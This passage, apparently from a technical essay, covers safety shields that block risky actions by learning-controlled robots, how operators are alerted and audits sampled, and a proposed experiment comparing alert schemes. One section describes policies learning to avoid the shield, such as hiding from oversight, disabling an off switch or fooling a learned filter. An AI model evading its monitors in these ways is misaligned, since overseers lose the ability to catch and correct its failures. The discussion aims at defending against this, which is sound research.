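An explanation shown only on request adds almost no burden. Rieder and colleagues designed their three levels of trees this way, with more detail only for operators who ask.

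Each time the shield intervenes, the system needs to log the state, the proposed and executed actions, their estimated risks, the threshold, and the versions of the policy and world model so that it can answer questions later. Without the version numbers, a developer who asks about an old intervention may get an explanation based on the current shield.

People can ask for an explanation only if they notice the intervention, so this approach suits passengers who feel a car brake better than developers who are asleep. A small light or icon that shows when the shield is acting could help people notice without requiring a response. An alert is still needed when p · B > c, because the person whose help is needed may be looking elsewhere.

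### Failures that a filter might hide

The most serious objection to this filtering is that it discards the rare failures nobody thought of, since they probably won't match any tier. Worse, the mistake may never be detected. Saketos and colleagues analyse this problem in a setting where only an expert review can show the system whether an answer was right. If the first few reviews go well by luck, a naive system classifies answers of this type as reliable and stops requesting reviews, so it never gets the evidence that would correct it.

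Their remedy is for the system to use the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably consistent with the reviews so far. This estimate starts at zero, so the system keeps requesting reviews until it has good evidence that it can stop. For 50,000 questions, with a penalty of 100 per error and 5 per review, their formula requires 258 correct answers in a row at a given confidence level before the system stops asking, even if the queue is always empty. Few operators would put up with 258 pointless alerts about each type of intervention.

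Random audits are another answer, and they take less work. A developer who examines 300 randomly chosen events from the log and finds nothing serious can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent are serious, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The sample should consist of events rather than single interventions, or most of it will be about trolleys. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a similar check at a large teaching hospital, where doctors dismissed 88.2 per cent of 38,409 very severe alerts and pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2 per cent of the dismissals they reviewed. With the invented costs used here, reviewing every dismissal would not be worthwhile, since 3.2 per cent is less than 5 per cent. The reviews still helped to show what was wrong with the alerts, half of which came from a single combination of blood thinners.

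An audit can show that serious cases are rare among the events the system didn't report, but not that there are none. A sample of 300 events will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in 100,000. If such a failure could kill someone, the system needs a better safety specification or a second, independent sensor, because no practical number of messages would reveal the failure.

### Policies that learn to avoid the shield

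Another objection is that a policy may change its behaviour once interventions have consequences. If a blocked action lowers the reward, or an escalation makes the robot wait ten minutes for an operator, training will favour behaviour that avoids interventions. The robot could learn to drive more safely, but it could also learn to take a route through a part of the warehouse where the shield fails to intervene because its model is wrong.

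Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analysed which learning algorithms adapt in this way. Some methods try many versions of a policy and keep those that get the most reward. Because the shield affects reward, these methods can favour policies that avoid it, for example by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch. Q-learning, a common method that assumes the best available action will follow each step, converges to the policy that would be best if no shield existed. Sarsa, a related method, ignores the shield if its updates use the next action that the policy proposes, and adapts to it if they use the action that the system carries out.

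Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter. A shield that looks up stored risks is harder to fool, but a policy could still exploit errors in the shield's model.

An algorithm that ignores the shield may keep interventions informative, because it gives the policy no incentive to propose different actions from those it would take without the shield. However, Q-learning's guarantee requires the agent to try every action many times, which a shield prevents for the actions it blocks. Langlois and Everitt also consider rewards for the executed action, so an explicit penalty for the proposed action would restore that incentive.

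The simplest precaution is to keep escalations out of training by connecting the alerts only after the policy has been trained and frozen. If engineers do penalise interventions during training, they should not assume that a falling intervention rate means the policy is safer until collisions and near misses, measured by something other than the shield, have also fallen.

### An experiment to test the whole proposal

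A convincing test would compare complete systems over several weeks. Operators would supervise a fleet of simulated delivery robots while doing other paid work, with different groups receiving different alerts:

| Group | What triggers a message |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; operators can consult the log and ask for explanations |
| 2 | Every intervention |
| 3 | Interventions and dangerous states, filtered by the rule p · B > c, grouped and tiered |
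| 4 | Uncertainty or lack of progress |
| 5 | Random moments |

Groups 3, 4 and 5 would get the same average number of messages, so that any difference between them comes from timing rather than volume. Half of each group would get an explanation with the message, and the other half only a notice that something had happened. In group 1, half could request explanations instead, and half would have only the log. Without this division, nobody could tell whether a good result came from the trigger or the explanation.

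The researchers would plant faults with known causes. Some faults, such as a policy that drives too fast near people, would lead to interventions, while others, such as a sensor that reads 8 metres instead of 4, would not. The researchers would also include a few dangerous states in which a quick response prevents a collision. The main measure would combine the damage from faults that operators missed or found late with the time they spent on messages. Secondary measures would include whether operators named the right cause, how well they did their other work, and how their response to true alerts changed between the first week and the last. Trust ratings would be useful only when compared with the robots' actual reliability.

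The experiment needn't be very large. Researchers need about 150 planted faults per group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a group that finds 60 per cent of the faults from one that finds 75 per cent. Thirty operators in each group, with five faults each, would provide that number, though the researchers would need somewhat more because one person's responses resemble each other.

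A company with real robots could follow the design of the Dutch trial. All its warehouses would start by only logging interventions, then switch to the new rule one at a time in random order. Every site would eventually get the alerts, and the company could compare each site before and after its switch, as long as the analysis accounted for changes over time that affected all sites, such as a busy December.

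If group 3's total cost were no lower than group 5's, the result would count against shield interventions as a signal, because messages at random moments would work just as well. If group 3 did better than group 5 but no better than group 4, interventions would carry useful information, but a company without a shield would have no reason to build one just for its alerts.
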